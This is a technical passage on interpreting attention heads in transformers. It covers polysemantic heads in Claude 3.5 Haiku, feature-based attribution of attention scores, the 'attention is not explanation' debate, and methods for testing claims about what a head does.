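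The original word remains recognizable after mixing, which is the best reply to the doubt that mixing raises. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's last-layer vectors back to its input vectors. In 93% of cases, the result was closer to the correct token than to any other in the same text. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions. A column's label is therefore a useful but incomplete clue to what the position contains. Mixing does not weaken claims about position alone, such as that a head attends one token back.

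### One head can do several jobs

An early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool for examining heads on a broad range of text, and with it they found that this head has two other behaviors:

| Text | Tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | two successive line breaks | from the later one to the earlier one |
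| Years | "1" and "776" | from "776" to "1" |
| Split words | "interpret" and "ability" | from "ability" to "interpret" |

The head attends to the previous token on years and split words, but on line breaks it attends back by the length of a line. Its previous-token score would therefore depend on how many years and split words a text contains.

Different tokens can have similar queries and keys, so what look like three behaviors might be one. Luger and colleagues checked this by plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviors formed separate clusters in all three plots. They are therefore fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. A more direct test, which they have not done, would be to construct three heads with one behavior each and check whether together they reproduce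 the original.

A smaller model provides causal evidence. Researchers examined about 5 million rows of attention from one head in a four-layer attention-only model. Attention to a few recent tokens was the most common pattern, followed by attention to special tokens, and many rows fitted none of the categories. The researchers then wrote code prompts for three behaviors. At the position where each behavior should matter, they replaced the head's row with one that attends only to BOS:

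| Behavior | Correct top prediction: intact | Correct top prediction: replaced | Probability of correct token: intact | Probability of correct token: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending from an indented line break to a more deeply indented one | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Replacing the row at other positions had little effect, so the model uses the same head in all three ways. However, the prompts were designed to bring out these behaviors, so the results don't show how often the model relies on each one in ordinary text.

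A head can also seem to have several functions because its single function has been described too narrowly. Earlier work had linked another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it was also active on sentiment labels and dialogue, but this time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In the examples they studied, the head found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Their best guess is that this is one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of cases and have no description precise enough to test on every example.

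### The visible token may not explain the attention

The rows and columns of an attention map are labeled with tokens, but a head computes its queries and keys from everything in the residual stream. For example, an induction head attends to "Dursley" because an earlier head has marked that position as following "Mrs".

To find such hidden causes, Luger and colleagues break each residual-stream vector into features, which are directions that each represent something recognizable, such as a country or a sound. If the vectors at positions i and j are approximately Σ_a f_a d_a and Σ_b g_b d_b, where the d's are feature directions and f and g are their strengths, then

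q_i·k_j ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (W_Q d_a)·(W_K d_b)

An attention score can be split into terms, each contributed by one pair of features. In a poem, one head attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, so it was doing induction on rhymes instead of on identical tokens. An induction metric based only on repeated tokens would not detect this behavior.

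In a text about a trip to Zambia, a middle-layer head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at the position of "a".

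This fits the head's behavior elsewhere, where it attends between places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar residual-stream vectors, with a mean cosine of 0.17. After W_Q and W_K are applied and the averages subtracted, the mean cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities.

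Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text about Zambia. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Attention is thus much lower for the matching country than for most others, but 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". These replacements change only the query. Removing the Zambia features from "a" while leaving "Ivory Coast" in place would test the key directly.

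Researchers can often trace hidden causes of this kind. Luger and colleagues found the earlier head by searching for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" and checking what those heads write. The two maps and the earlier head's output explain far more than the later map alone. Luger and colleagues also found that token-level patterns are easier to read in early layers than in middle ones.

### Different weights can give the same output

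Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before most of the work on transformer heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, which pass information from word to word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors, which the model uses to make a prediction. If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

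Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" in "what a waste of time", but weights that highlighted "was" instead gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

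Mixing probably explains some of this, because the network's vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste". In a simpler model with no mixing before the attention layer, the correlation on IMDb was about 0.67.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one. For a fairer comparison, they trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They found such models, but the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier experiments without affecting predictions.

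They then used different sets of weights to guide a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores on two medical tasks and two collections of film reviews:

| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
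| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks and almost tied for first on the other, so they tend to pick out informative words. This does not prove that the original model made its predictions because of those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

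They also found that some of Jain and Wallace's tasks barely need attention. On news articles, a model with equal attention weights scored 0.960, and one with learned weights scored 0.964, so changing the weights on such a task is a poor test. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments.

For transformers, Brunner and colleagues proved a related result mathematically. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and many different weights can give the same average. Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. In general, with n tokens and value vectors of d_v dimensions, there are at least

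n − d_v − 1

independent ways to change a row without changing its sum or the head's output. Softmax weights are all positive, so sufficiently small changes of this kind also keep them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 63 such directions in a text of 128 tokens. Pascual and colleagues kept to 64 tokens to avoid this problem.

Brunner and colleagues therefore propose "effective attention", which removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak on SEP, as we would expect if SEP's value vectors are close to zero. In the example with three tokens, it turns (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) into (0, 0.2, 0.4). The first token, whose value is zero, gets no weight. But the new weights don't sum to one, and the third token now gets more weight than the second, although the head attended mostly to the second. The original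 map is therefore still needed to see where the head attended. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, which keeps each row a probability distribution.

The strongest technical reply is *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021). Alternative weights are realistic only if the head could produce them from queries and keys, and the rank of the score matrix before the softmax cannot exceed the length of the key vectors. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternatives per review, all of which required a higher rank than the head's limit of 64. However, random alternatives are unlikely to have low rank, so this result does not rule out specially constructed ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are closer to unique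 than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but not guaranteed to be unique.

The problem is also less serious for sharp patterns. If a head puts all its attention on the previous token, other attention weights can give exactly the same output only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. A clear diagonal is therefore usually more tightly constrained than widely spread attention.

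A model can also produce different outputs with similar attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had been told not to use a particular word. Where failures were most common, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently, but they do not explain why the model obeyed in some cases and not in others.

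### How to test a claim about a head

Suppose a head has a strong previous-token line on one sentence, and a researcher suspects that it joins the pieces of split words. The researcher should first check the shape of the head's attention on a broad sample of text, including code and other languages. If the suspicion is right, the line should be strong at the later pieces of split words and weaker between whole words. The researcher should classify individual rows, because an average can merge several behaviors, and report how many rows fit no category. For some kinds of line break, about 87% of the rows for the head in the four-layer model fit no category.

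A head's value vectors show whether its attention can have much effect. Their length and the rank of the head's updates help distinguish an idle head from an active one, or from one that adds the same vector at every position.

Attribution can suggest what the head responds to and what it writes. For split words, the query and key should contain features for the two pieces, and the output should carry information about the first piece to the second. But this method examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it does not show competition between tokens, as Luger and colleagues point out. A head can attend to A when A is present and otherwise to B by giving A a higher score. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B falls back on BOS in this way.

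Researchers can test whether the model uses the behavior by intervening on the head. They can redirect its attention at the second piece of a word and measure how the model's predictions change, then repeat this at positions where the claim implies little effect. They can also swap in the value vector of a different first piece to test what information the head passes on. If the head supplies the identity of the first piece, the predictions should move towards those for the other word. Comparing the head with a rule that always attends a fixed distance back is also useful, because adjacent tokens are often related for several reasons at once.

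The final test is to write down a rule and predict the head's attention on new inputs, including some where it should not respond. The maps and attributions for the line-width head suggested that it links the two parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The test also needs ordinary text. The head that picks out foreign cities did so in 98% of constructed sentences, but many of its examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit the rule.

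A researcher can also predict how changing the weights will change the map. One head in GPT-2 small attends from "red" to "green" and "blue" but not to "red" itself, which leaves its main diagonal dark. For a vector x, the score of a token with itself is

Σ_m λ_m (p_m·x)²

where λ_m and p_m are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the symmetric part of the matrix that combines W_Q and W_K. Negative eigenvalues lower this score. If they cause the dark diagonal, weakening them should brighten it. Setting them to zero did so, and related words still had high scores with one another. The experiment supports this explanation of where the head attends, but it does not test what the model uses the head for.
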